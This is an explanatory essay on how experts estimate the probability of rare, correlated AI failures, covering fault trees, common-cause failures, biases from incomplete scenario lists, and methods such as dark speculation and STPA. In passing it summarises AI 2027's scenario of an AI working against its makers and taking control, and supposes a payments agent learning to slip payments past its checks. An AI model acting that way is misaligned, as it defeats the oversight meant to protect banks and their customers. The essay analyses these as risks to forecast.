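# How experts forecast rare, linked failures of AI systems

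## What a rare, linked failure is and how its probability is put together

Some failures of AI systems cause serious harm only if several things go wrong together. For example, an AI system makes an error, a second piece of software fails to catch it, and the person on duty approves the result. A forecaster who multiplies the chances of those three events gets a very small number, which is right only if the events are independent. Often they aren't, because the second piece of software may run on the same AI model as the first, and the person on duty may have learned to trust both. Few such failures have happened, so forecasters have little data, and the harm can be so large that a modest mistake in the probability changes which decision is sensible.

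The methods for estimating these probabilities come mostly from engineering. As Jackson, Raman and colleagues recount in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the first large study of this kind was the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in 1975. Its analysts broke a reactor accident down into smaller events, estimated the probability of each and combined the estimates using a logical diagram. This is harder to do for AI because a general-purpose system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that nobody specified beforehand, whereas engineers can list most of the ways in which a reactor's parts fail. The estimates also can't be checked against past events, as an insurer checks a flood model against past floods, because the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not occurred.

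### Incidents, scenarios and linked failures

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or failure of an AI system causes harm or nearly does. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, proposes a narrower definition in *Name it to tame it*. It would reserve "AI incident" for events that lead to actual harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or damage to property, and call an event that is only potentially harmful an "AI hazard". The wider definition is more useful for rare failures, because a near miss is evidence about the disaster that would have followed if the last safeguard had also failed. Risk analysts use "hazard" differently. The glossary of *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) defines it as the source of a risk, often a capability or tendency of an AI model.

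A scenario is a described chain of events from a first fault to a harm. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say a scenario should specify the event that starts the chain, the conditions it needs, the human actions and system states that follow in causal order, the barriers that might stop it, and the harm at the end. They take their idea of risk from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who described it as a triplet of what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be.

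A linked failure needs several things to go wrong, and one going wrong makes the others more likely. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), a paper on testing AI systems, gives the example of lightning and storms, which can each occur alone but often occur together and then do more damage. The paper adds that risk models often leave out this kind of dependence because one event makes the other more likely but not certain.

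Many linked failures have a common cause, a single condition that makes several parts or safeguards fail together. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) describes these as multiple component failures "from shared root causes". In its guidance on recording these events, the NRC includes both components that failed and components that would have failed if the plant had needed them. The same rule makes sense for AI safeguards. Three checks that share a flaw would count as having failed together from the day they were installed, even if the first dangerous error came years later.

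### Where the forecasts come from

Forecasts of AI failures come from expert surveys, forecasting tournaments, quantitative risk models and written scenarios. In a survey, researchers ask many specialists the same questions and report the spread of their answers. In a tournament, participants give probabilities for events with a fixed deadline, and the organisers score them once the outcome is clear. A superforecaster is someone with a record of unusual accuracy in such contests. Both methods produce a number for a broad question, such as whether AI will cause a disaster of a certain size by a certain year, but neither requires respondents to say how the disaster would happen.

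People who build a quantitative risk model first describe how harm could happen as a chain of events, then estimate each link and calculate the result. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a six-step version, developed on cyberattacks that use AI. The result is a statement such as an X percent probability of more than Y dollars of damage in a year. A written scenario also describes a chain of events, but usually as a narrative and without a probability. Touzet and colleagues mention an intermediate case, a 2017 diagram by Barrett and Baum of the main routes by which an artificial superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. Barrett and Baum left the numbers for others to fill in.

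These sources overlap more than they appear to. Data on AI failures are scarce, so Murray and colleagues get many of their step probabilities by asking experts, who may spend up to a month working part-time on a single risk model. Superforecasters could supply some of the numbers instead. Participants at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues thought that good generalist forecasters could rival specialists on certain estimates, but doubted that this would be true of highly technical questions about AI. If the same few specialists supply estimates for both a survey and a risk model, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

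### How the probabilities combine

Murray and colleagues calculate risk as the product of how often a chain of events starts, the probability that it runs to the end, and the size of the harm. That probability is usually the most complicated of the three factors, and analysts build it from two operations, "and" and "or". In a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of faults that could cause it, every junction is an "and" or an "or".

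"And" means that all the events must happen. If two independent events each have a probability of 0.1, the probability of both is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. For a path with k steps,

P(path) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ.

"Or" means that any one of the events is enough. Here it is easiest to work out the chance that none of them happens and subtract it from 1. With the same two events the answer is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19, slightly less than 0.2 because both may happen on the same occasion. For K independent paths to the same harm,

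P(at least one path) = 1 − (1 − P₁)(1 − P₂) … (1 − Pₖ), with k running up to K.

Every extra "and" pushes the probability down, and every extra "or" pushes it up.

The multiplication for "and" takes independence for granted: the assumption that one event's happening does not change the probability of another. The rule that always holds uses a conditional probability, the probability of one event given that another has happened:

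P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose A and B each still have a probability of 0.1, but B happens half the time when A does. The probability of both is then 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, five times what it would be if they were independent, even though neither event is more likely on its own.

A common cause can produce a much larger gap. Suppose a data centre has two power lines, each of which fails on one day in a thousand. If the failures are independent, both lines fail on the same day about once in 2,700 years. If a tenth of each line's failures instead come from one substation that feeds both, the lines fail together on about one day in ten thousand, or once in 27 years, and testing each line separately would not reveal the problem.

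Jackson and colleagues report that most current AI risk models assume independence, and that this assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software escape detection, which makes both steps of an attack easier. Modelers assume independence partly because assessing every pair of uncertain quantities that might vary together takes a lot of work. Five quantities form ten pairs, and ten form forty-five.

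### A payments agent with three checks

Suppose that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, handles payments for many banks. It makes 10 dangerous errors a year. Each error has to get past three checks before it does harm, and each check misses one error in ten. If the checks are independent, the number of errors that pass all three is

10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 a year,

or once in a century. That is an average, and it leaves a chance of nearly 10 percent of at least one such failure in any given decade.

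The calculation covers only errors that go through the checks. A thief who stole the agent's credentials might send payments by a route that bypasses all three checks. If that happened once in fifty years, it would add 0.02 a year and triple the total. Examining the three checks more carefully would not have revealed this risk.

The step probabilities may also be wrong. If each check actually misses two errors in ten, the rate is 10 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08 a year, or about once in twelve years. Doubling all three miss rates multiplies the failure rate by eight, while doubling just one would only double it.

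The checks can also fail from a shared cause. If all three run on one AI model and miss exactly the same errors, the second and third checks catch nothing the first one missed, and one error gets through every year. That is a hundred times the original estimate, even though each check still misses just one error in ten.

The last possible source of error is the estimate of the loss. If a failure costs $1 billion and there are 0.01 failures a year, the expected loss is $10 million a year. If one failure in ten spread from bank to bank and cost $100 billion, the average failure would cost $10.9 billion and the expected loss would be $109 million a year, with the frequency unchanged. The $100 billion failures would account for more than nine-tenths of that average. A distribution of losses has a fat tail when very large losses are common enough to dominate the average in this way. This makes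 it hard to estimate the average loss from experience, because a person who had seen five of these failures would more likely than not have seen none of the $100 billion ones. Murray and colleagues concede that their method probably underestimates the total risk when losses have a fat tail, and recommend modelling the extreme losses separately.

An analyst has to take these problems roughly in the order above. Scenarios must be listed before their steps can be estimated, and the steps must be separated before anyone can ask which of them share a cause. The likely loss depends on which chain of events has occurred. Experts supply many of the numbers, so how to question them comes next, then how to test the result, and finally how to present it to a decision-maker.

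### Three kinds of neglect, and the opposite mistake

A forecast can be too low for several reasons, and the reason can't be identified from the final number alone. Suppose the payments failure really happens about once in ten years, but a forecaster has put it at once in a hundred years. The checks may work as described, but the forecaster may have left out another route to the same harm that adds 0.09 failures a year. Or the forecaster may have included the right scenario but underestimated its probability, because each check misses slightly more than two errors in ten. Or the forecaster may have treated linked events as separate. In that case each check does miss one error in ten overall, but the second misses about a third of the errors that got past the first, and the third misses about a third of those that remain.

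These problems need different remedies. Testing each check more, separately, would expose the wrong miss rates. It would not help with the linked checks, because their separate records are already accurate. For those, the analyst needs to run the same errors through all three checks and count how often they miss the same ones. Neither kind of testing helps with a route that bypasses the checks.

Nuclear regulators use a similar division. *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017), written for the NRC, distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in probabilistic risk assessments (PRAs). Parameter uncertainty is about the values that go into the model. Model uncertainty arises where experts have no agreed way to represent something, such as common-cause failure. Completeness uncertainty is about contributors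 to risk that are missing from the model, which the guidance divides into known and unknown ones. Analysts can put a cautious upper limit on the risk that a known contributor might add. For unknown ones, the guidance relies on other protections, such as safety margins.

AI risk models have gaps of both sorts. Murray and colleagues could combine their types of attacker, target and method of attack in 560 ways, but they kept only a small selection, favouring combinations that had been common in the past. They also set to zero the term that would normally allow for paths outside the model. They argue that new combinations probably make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next twelve months. That is reasonable for ordinary losses but less so for rare failures, which hardly appear in the historical record. Jackson and colleagues conclude that many current methods may in effect give a lower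 bound on the risk, which is still useful for comparing safeguards but much less useful for declaring a system safe.

One case falls between a wrong probability and a missed link. Suppose that the one-in-ten miss rate of all three checks comes from a single test, and that the true rate, the same for all three, is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15. The average rate is still 0.1, but the probability that all three checks miss, which is the average of the cubes, is 0.00175 instead of 0.001. The expected rate is therefore 0.0175 failures a year, or about once in 57 years. The checks may operate independently, but the analyst's uncertainty about the miss rate applies to all three. Drouin and colleagues call this the state-of-knowledge correlation, and it arises whenever an analyst uses the same data to estimate the probabilities of two or more events.

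Forecasters can also overestimate the probability of a linked failure. If the three checks were so different that each missed only errors the others caught, nothing would pass all three, and an estimate of once in a century would be too high. The NRC has warned that uncertainties in the analysis can lead to an overestimate of common-cause failure, and its staff have discussed the need for better guidance on which components to group together as likely to fail for the same reason. Touzet and colleagues point out that an expert may overrate a recent, prominent failure or a much-discussed theoretical risk compared with duller, more frequent ones. A long list of scenarios may also include the same failure twice, for example by listing one theft as both "stolen credentials" and "misuse by an insider", so that adding up the probabilities counts it twice.

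## How stories and survey formats narrow the list of scenarios

A scenario that nobody lists adds nothing to the estimated risk. Many forecasts try to allow for missing scenarios with a category marked "other" or a margin for unknown causes. This only helps if people can judge how large to make it, and experiments going back to the 1970s suggest that they usually make it too small.

### Removing branches from a diagram

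Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, showed college students a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six named branches (the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Most of the named branches listed more specific causes, such as cold weather or loose connections. The students imagined 100 trips delayed because the car wouldn't start, and estimated how many of the delays each branch caused. The researchers warned them in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

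Some students saw the full diagram, and others saw one of two versions with three branches missing. Removing a branch doesn't change why cars fail, so its share should have moved into "other". Students who saw the full diagram attributed 39 percent of failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief, and 7.8 percent to "other". Students whose diagram lacked those three branches should therefore have put about 46.8 percent in "other". They put 14 percent there, and gave the battery 43.2 percent, compared with 26.4 percent on the full diagram.

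The researchers repeated the test on professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results for both groups. The last column below shows how much of the missing share people moved into "other".

| Who answered | Branches removed | "Other" should have been | "Other" was | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
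| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% | 41% |

Slovic and colleagues say the mechanics were almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics recovered more than twice as much of the missing share as students who saw the same diagram. Still, most of the missing share went to the branches that remained. Mechanics who saw the shortened diagram blamed the fuel system for about 23 percent of failures, against under 10 percent among those who saw all the branches. The groups were small, with 13 mechanics seeing the full diagram and 16 the shortened one.

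These are shares of a fixed number of failures, so they don't show whether an incomplete diagram also lowers the estimate of the total. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram did think a car was less likely to fail to start for any reason. This result is more worrying for a forecaster of AI failures. In the payments agent example, credential theft accounted for two-thirds of the expected failures, and a reviewer given a diagram of just the three checks would probably miss most of the failures caused by theft.

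### Why people miss what is not on the page

Slovic and colleagues attribute the effect to availability, the habit of judging an event as likely when examples of it come easily to mind. The word "battery" brings many more examples to mind than "other" does. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested this against two other explanations. People might trust that whoever drew the diagram had included everything important, or they might be unsure where a cause belongs and file it under a branch that is still there. For example, a corroded wire could count as a battery problem or an ignition problem. They found that availability did bias the estimates and that ambiguous categories made the bias worse, but changing how credible the diagram seemed made no difference.

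Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, proposed another explanation, that people begin by dividing the probability equally among the categories they see, then adjust too little for what they know. Stolen credentials would start at one half if a form offers only "stolen credentials" and "everything else", but at one tenth if it lists them among ten causes. They found this pattern in five studies and argue that the earlier explanations can't fully account for it.

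Equal shares can't fully explain the original car experiment either. A student who ignored everything they knew about cars and divided the failures evenly would give 4/7 of them, or 57 percent, to the three removed branches and "other" together on the full diagram. On the shortened diagram, the same student would give "other" a quarter, a drop of 32 percentage points. The share assigned by the students in the experiment dropped by 33 points on one shortened diagram and 38 on the other. The samples are small, but the difficulty of recalling unlisted causes probably added to the effect.

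Knowledge of the subject reduces the bias without removing it. Fox and Clemen found it even in leading experts on decision analysis, who advise others on assessing probabilities. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000) reports experiments in which people who knew more about the subject were more accurate but still didn't adjust fully for the missing branches. The obvious remedy of asking people to think of more causes can backfire. In the same experiments, people who had to produce more causes gave "other" a smaller share than those who produced fewer. They found the task hard and apparently took the difficulty as a sign that few other causes existed. This happened mainly to people who knew little about the subject, while those who knew more relied on the causes they had recalled.

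### One leading system and one decisive moment

Written scenarios also direct attention to some causes and away from others. A well-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. China steals one of its models, and the race between the two countries tightens. In October 2027 a leaked memo reveals evidence that the newest system, Agent-4, is working against its makers, and a committee has to decide whether to keep using it. In one ending the committee keeps using it, and AI systems eventually take control and kill nearly everyone. In the other the committee slows development, and people keep control.

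The scenario follows four conventions that are common in stories of AI catastrophe: one system is well ahead of the others, the outcome depends on one decision or event, each step has a date, and an actor, here the AI itself, causes the harm intentionally. All four make the story easier to follow and its claims easier to dispute, since a reader can point to the month where the story becomes inaccurate.

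Stories also leave out many scenarios. A writer who looks for a villain and a turning point is unlikely to think of the payments failure described earlier. It has no leading system, because every bank uses the same ordinary product. Nobody intends the harm, and there may be no meeting at which someone could have stopped it. The decision that mattered might have been a purchasing manager's choice, years before, to run all three checks on one AI model.

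A familiar story can also make the scenario it describes seem more probable. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated how many people die each year from 41 causes. The participants judged homicide about as common as death from stroke, though strokes killed about 11 times as many people. Two newspapers also printed about three times as many articles on deaths from homicide as on deaths from disease. Slovic and colleagues caution that the coverage may shape readers' worries or reflect them. They also recall that after biologists raised remote risks of recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) in the 1970s, people soon discussed hypothetical dangers as if they were real. A forecaster who has read a great deal about AI takeover could overestimate its probability in the same way.

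### Harms that build up and interact

Some writers on catastrophic AI risk reject the focus on a single decisive event. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks from accumulative ones. A decisive catastrophe is sudden and typically results from the actions of a very powerful AI system. In an accumulative one, smaller harms such as manipulation, weaker security, surveillance and economic disruption build up and make one another worse. Society becomes less able to absorb shocks, until an event it would once have survived causes it to collapse.

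Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), one that doesn't require any AI system to plan a takeover. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over this work, institutions have less reason to serve people, and people are less able to correct the ones that stop doing so. Losses of influence in one area spread to others. For example, companies that no longer depend on human labour can use their wealth to influence laws, which may then make it easier to replace more people.

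Both accounts matter for linked failures because a gradual change can raise the probability of a sudden one. Suppose a few quiet years encourage the banks in the payments example to cut the staff who review the agent's payments, and the human check now misses five errors in ten instead of one. If the other two checks work as before and all three are independent, the failure rate rises fivefold, from 0.01 to 10 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 a year, without any event that a newspaper or incident database would record.

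Accumulative accounts are hard to check. *AI 2027* made claims about particular months, but a claim that several harms will eventually combine is compatible with almost any sequence of events, and neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues offer a probability that could be scored later. The difficulty of checking these accounts is a reason to turn them into more specific scenarios rather than leave them off the list.

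### Lists of risks and questions with a deadline

Survey designers can leave out combinations of risks without meaning to. Experts typically rate each risk on a list separately, as in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, where 272 experts rated the severity of 24 risks. An expert who thinks a cyberattack would be far worse during a wave of false information can mention this in a comment, but has no obvious place to give the probability of both happening together. If she raises her rating for both risks, anyone who adds up the ratings will count the combination twice, and if she raises neither, the total will leave it out.

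The way a list divides its subject also affects how important each part seems. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged one branch of the car diagram more important when it was presented as two separate branches. A survey with four categories for misuse and one for accidents might therefore make misuse look more important before anyone has considered the evidence.

Forecasting tournaments have a different constraint, because organisers can't score a question without a clear event and a deadline. For example, organisers might ask, "Will a single AI failure cause at least $100 billion of damage before 2031?" If thirty separate failures cost $5 billion each, the total would be $150 billion, but the correct answer would still be no. It would also be no if human oversight had only eroded enough to make a disaster likely in 2032.

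Unlike a list, questions of this kind cover every route to the event, including those nobody has thought of. But the forecaster still has to imagine the routes, with little help. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) complain that most prediction markets use vague prompts, such as whether a terrorist attack will occur in Paris before a given date.

A yes-or-no question may also push the estimate up. If Fox and Clemen are right that people start by dividing probability equally among the options, a forecaster starts near one half and will overestimate a very rare event if they adjust too little. If the same event were one item in a list of twenty, the forecaster would start near one in twenty, and if it were missing from the list, they would probably give it too little probability. Estimates from a survey and a tournament could therefore differ widely, mostly because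 of how the questions were formatted.

### The worst event so far

Past events also limit the list. People tend to treat the worst event on record as the worst that can happen, which Carpenter and colleagues, following the writer Nassim Taleb, call the Lucretius problem. Slovic and colleagues cite a 1962 study by the geographer Robert Kates of people living and working on flood plains. Recent floods seemed to set an upper limit on the losses that managers thought worth worrying about. Kates blamed an inability to imagine floods that had never occurred.

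A little arithmetic shows why this is a mistake even when nothing about the hazard has changed. Suppose that the worst loss of each year comes from the same distribution, independently of other years, and that ties never happen. After n years of records, each of the next m years is as likely as any earlier one to contain the largest loss of the whole period. The chance that the record falls within those m years is

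P(new record) = m ÷ (n + m).

With ten years of data, there is an even chance that the next ten years will include an event worse than any in the data. The formula does not estimate how much worse. For AI the chance is probably higher, because the systems are becoming more capable and more widely used, which shifts the distribution. Carpenter and colleagues similarly warn that the largest harms may grow over time.

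The same tendency affects the choice of scenarios as well as the size of the loss. Murray and colleagues prefer familiar kinds of cyberattack, for instance, which will tend to leave out any kind that has only just become possible. Developers' safety tests can include attacks that have never happened, but, as Carpenter and colleagues observe, they are still limited to hazards the testers have thought of.

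Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. Over time, more catastrophes will happen and join the first group. Writing scenarios moves some of them from the third group to the second before they do harm. Carpenter and colleagues assume that nobody forgets an event once it has been observed or imagined, which is optimistic. Slovic and colleagues note that people buy more earthquake insurance after an earthquake and then steadily less as memories fade.

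### What a detailed story can reveal

The conventions of *AI 2027* are a problem if forecasters read only that kind of story, but they are no reason to avoid stories. Someone writing a story has to explain how one event leads to the next, and may find a link that is easy to miss in a list of causes.

*AI 2027* describes several events that affect one another. The theft of the model makes the race closer, which makes the committee less willing to stop when it sees signs of danger. A survey with separate questions about theft, international competition and a loss of control would collect a probability for each, but no information about how they affect one another.

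Slovic and colleagues give the example of the DC-10, an airliner whose designers had not realised that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. Any list of parts would include both the compartment and the controls, but to find the danger, someone had to trace what the loss of pressure would damage. Slovic and colleagues also describe dams and levees, which make floods rarer but encourage people to build on the land behind them. Average yearly losses ended up larger than before, which an analyst looking only at the dam would miss.

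Carpenter and colleagues therefore defend detailed scenarios. They take as their model an exercise in which the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program asked insurers to estimate their losses from a radioactive car bomb in Atlanta, with a given street corner, time of day and wind direction. No such attack had happened. The details let each insurer work out which of its customers were in the path of the contamination, and it had to add up property damage, interrupted business and injured workers from the same explosion. If each department had estimated its own worst year, nobody would have asked how much the company would owe if all three kinds of claims arrived together.

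Carpenter and colleagues also ask that a scenario include points at which a different action would have prevented the disaster. Including these points makes the scenario more useful to someone choosing safeguards and requires the writer to state which earlier events the harm depends on. They support this approach with a mathematical model and examples from insurance, but they did not run a trial comparing forecasters who worked from stories with forecasters who worked from lists. Detail can also make a story seem more probable, when each added condition should make it less so.

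One answer is to use stories for planning without treating them as predictions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mainly by language models under human direction, recommends choosing scenarios that are plausible, consequential and hard to prepare for, as military planners do. It warns against planning around comfortable futures that merely seem probable. This approach helps planners decide what to prepare for, but an insurer or regulator who needs to estimate the total risk still has to assign probabilities to the scenarios and allow for the ones that are missing.

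### Evidence from AI experts

None of these omission experiments tested AI specialists, and the nearest evidence is about how they estimate dates. Sarma and colleagues report that in a large survey of AI researchers, asking about the same milestone in different ways could shift the estimated date by 10 to 15 years. This is evidence that the researchers' answers depend on the form of the question, but it doesn't show that they would overlook a missing cause. The survey also found a larger gap between the median estimates for machines that outperform humans at every task (2047) and for the full automation of labour (2116). Sarma and colleagues attribute that gap partly to the extra time needed to put AI to use, so it is weaker evidence of the effect of wording.

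Researchers could test for this effect in AI specialists directly and at little expense. They could give one group a full diagram of how the payments agent might fail, and another group the same diagram without the shared AI model or the stolen credentials. Both groups would estimate the total number of failures in a year and the share due to each cause. If the second group gave a lower total and put too little in "other", that would show the effect extends to AI specialists. The mechanics' results suggest that it does, though probably more weakly than among students.

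## How to find the scenarios that are missing

If specialists give too little weight to causes they can't see, someone has to show them more causes. Analysts can find these by writing stories about disasters, by going through an inventory of what an AI system can do and access, or by mapping how the people and software around it control one another. These methods tend to produce different scenarios, and there is little evidence so far about how much any of them improves a forecast.

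### Storytellers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure they call dark speculation. An agency, which could be an insurer, a charity or a government office, writes a detailed story of one catastrophe. A separate group of underwriters, the people at insurance companies who judge and price risks, reads the story and estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost. The agency combines their answers with estimates for events that have happened, publishes the story and the new total, and begins another story.

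Each round should identify one previously unimagined catastrophe. In one story, a terrorist uses an AI model to design a nerve agent, gets access to a laboratory to make it, and releases it on the New York subway. A specialist in only AI models, laboratories or transport systems might not have thought of this catastrophe, because it depends on all three.

Carpenter and colleagues keep the writers and underwriters apart so that the underwriters can be skeptical of each story. Someone who has spent weeks making a disaster believable may come to believe in it too much. They worry about a "red line" event, one with an expected loss so large that a regulator would ban or delay AI because of it. If the underwriters are as anxious as the writers, one exaggerated estimate can push the total over that line, especially in the early rounds, when there are few other estimates to dilute it.

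In Carpenter and colleagues' mathematical model, separating the people who write the stories from the underwriters who estimate their probability helps if the underwriters lower their estimates enough as a story becomes more exaggerated. Carpenter and colleagues assume that underwriters do this, and suggest that how well they do it depends on their experience. Underwriters have plenty of experience with fires and storms but very little with AI catastrophes, and they read the same news as the people who write the stories.

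### The terrorism-insurance exercise

The idea comes from the US exercise with an imaginary radioactive bomb in Atlanta. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reports that insurers generally stopped covering terrorism after the attacks of 11 September 2001 because they thought the possible losses were too high for the premiums they charged. Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002, and the Treasury now collects data from insurers every year. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), each collection has included a new scenario.

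The Atlanta bomb scenario was set on a date that had already passed. It was part of the 2024 exercise, which collected data for 2023, according to the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). Insurers could therefore presumably work from policies they had sold rather than guess what they would cover in a future year.

This is a precedent for only half of what Carpenter and colleagues want from underwriters. The Treasury asked insurers how much they would lose if the bomb went off, but not how likely that was. Insurers could work out the loss from their own policies, but they have no similar records for estimating how often AI systems will cause a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

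### What the estimate adds to history

Carpenter and colleagues compare an analyst who uses their procedure with one who relies on the historical record. From history, an analyst can estimate the frequency of an event by dividing the number of past events by the number of years, and the size of the loss by averaging past losses. Anything that has never happened gets a frequency of zero. The analyst who speculates adds a second term for imagined events:

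expected yearly loss = (fₒ × Lₒ) + (fᵢ × Lᵢ).

Here f is the number of events per year, L is the average loss per event, and the subscripts stand for observed and imagined. Each additional kind of event adds a term. Carpenter and colleagues call the result the process-knowable risk estimate because it leaves out events that nobody has yet observed or imagined.

The analyst who relies on history may still think of an imagined event by chance. If the probability of that is π, this analyst's estimate is lower than the speculating analyst's, on average, by

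(1 − π) × fᵢ × Lᵢ.

Suppose that ordinary payment mistakes have happened five times a year and that each has cost the banks $2 million, for a total of $10 million a year. A team then imagines the theft of the agent's credentials. The underwriters expect such a theft once in fifty years at a cost of $1 billion, which adds $20 million a year and raises the estimate to $30 million. An analyst who had a one-in-four chance of thinking of the theft without the team would estimate $15 million on average, which is too low by $15 million (0.75 × $20 million).

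But that $15 million is a shortfall only if the underwriters are right. The formula compares the history-based estimate with the speculating analyst's estimate, because nobody knows the true expected loss. If the theft would happen once in 500 years on average, the true expected loss is $12 million a year. An analyst who had never thought of theft would estimate $10 million, which is much closer to that than $30 million is.

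In general, adding a missing scenario brings the total closer to the truth only if its estimated contribution is less than twice the true one. For an event that has never happened, a twofold error is small. Carpenter and colleagues argue that even a biased choice of scenarios is better than none, as long as it produces new ones. This follows in their model because they assume that underwriters' errors about losses average out to zero. More detail in a scenario makes those errors smaller but doesn't change their average.

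They also consider an analyst who has no formal procedure but gets better at noticing dangers over time. For this analyst, speculation helps most in the early rounds.

### An inventory of the AI system

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the AI system rather than from a story about a disaster that someone has already thought of. It divides what matters about the system into its capabilities, the subjects it knows about, its "affordances" (the tools, permissions and surroundings that let it act), and the parts of society it could harm. Each category branches into smaller groups, over five levels, down to individual hazards.

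The assessor then takes one item at a time and asks what would become possible if it reached its highest plausible level while everything else stayed the same. Wisakanto and colleagues call this bottleneck analysis. One item for the payments agent would be its permission to change records. If a bank let the agent edit suppliers' account details as well as send money, a single error could misdirect every later payment to that supplier. An assessor would not find this scenario from a diagram of three checks on individual payments.

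Assessors look for harm from competence as well as from mistakes. An agent that is very good at getting payments through quickly might learn which ones the checks tend to stop and find ways to keep them from being stopped. Wisakanto and colleagues think harms of this sort are harder to predict and likely to be larger, because standard tests mostly look for failures to do a task. Assessors can then ask how two items might make each other worse, since linked failures are most likely to appear in these interactions.

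After finding a hazard, the assessor works forward from a feature of the system, such as permission to edit accounts, to the harm it could lead to. The assessor also starts from a harm, such as money in a criminal's account, and works backward to how it could have happened. Working backward is more likely to reveal the stolen credentials, because it isn't limited to the agent's errors.

Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately choose breadth over depth, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. The hazards at the lowest levels of their inventory are only examples, and assessors have to add their own from incident databases, interviews with specialists or catalogues made for other fields. For example, the phishing entry in a catalogue of cyberattacks might prompt an assessor to think of an AI system that writes a convincing personal message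 to each victim.

The inventory is therefore good for reminding an assessor of dangers that someone already understands, but less useful for dangers that nobody understands yet. Its categories deliberately overlap so that fewer hazards are left out, but this makes double counting more likely.

### Looking for unsafe control

A system can cause harm even when every part works as its designers intended. Analysts can look for such cases with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method developed by the engineers Nancy Leveson and John Thomas.

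The analyst first lists the losses that people want to avoid and the dangerous conditions that could lead to them. The analyst then draws a diagram showing who or what gives instructions, who or what receives them, and what information comes back. For each instruction, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe. It might be missing, be given when it shouldn't be, come too early or too late, or last too long or not long enough. Finally, the analyst works out what could cause each of these problems, such as missing information or a mistaken belief about how the system works.

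Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems: a tool that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, software that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, and image generators that artists use for storyboards. With the sepsis tool, they found that a patient could die if a doctor misreads an imperfect alert or trusts it too much. An audit of the model alone could miss this danger, because the model's accuracy might be acceptable. They also noted that if a hospital requires doctors to use the alerts, the tool partly controls the doctors, even though it is officially advisory.

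They also found problems in the organisations that build AI. The people who develop a model often have no contact with the people who collected its data. Staff responsible for safety may not have time to review a dataset before launch. Retraining a model or using it for something new can make old safeguards inadequate. Rismani and colleagues point out that one scenario can combine several of these problems, such as a gap in the data and a doctor's misunderstanding, which makes the method useful for finding linked failures.

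*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts STPA to an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar by reading events, changing them and sending emails. This is the closest application to the payments agent. Actions that each seem harmless can cause harm together. If the user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting, the agent might move the meeting and tell colleagues why.

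To prevent this, Doshi and colleagues wrote a rule that private details must not reach people who aren't attending an event. Another rule required the agent to notify everyone attending whenever it changed an event. They tested their approach in a formal model, using software that searches through possible sequences of actions. The software quickly found leaks when there were no rules, but found none in the sequences it searched after the rules were added. Because they started with the leak as their example, their work is better evidence that STPA can turn a known danger into rules than that it can discover an unknown one.

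Researchers have also applied STPA to the tools that analysts use. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) examines tools in which a language model helps engineers look for hazards. The dangers it identifies include a request to the model that nobody logs and a report that is emailed before anyone has resolved its errors. An analyst who asks a language model for more scenarios should therefore at least keep a record of what the model produces.

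### A payments failure with no broken part

In the payments example, one instruction is a check's order to hold a payment until a person has looked at it. The earlier calculation covered only dangerous payments that no check holds. Forecasters can use STPA to find other possible scenarios.

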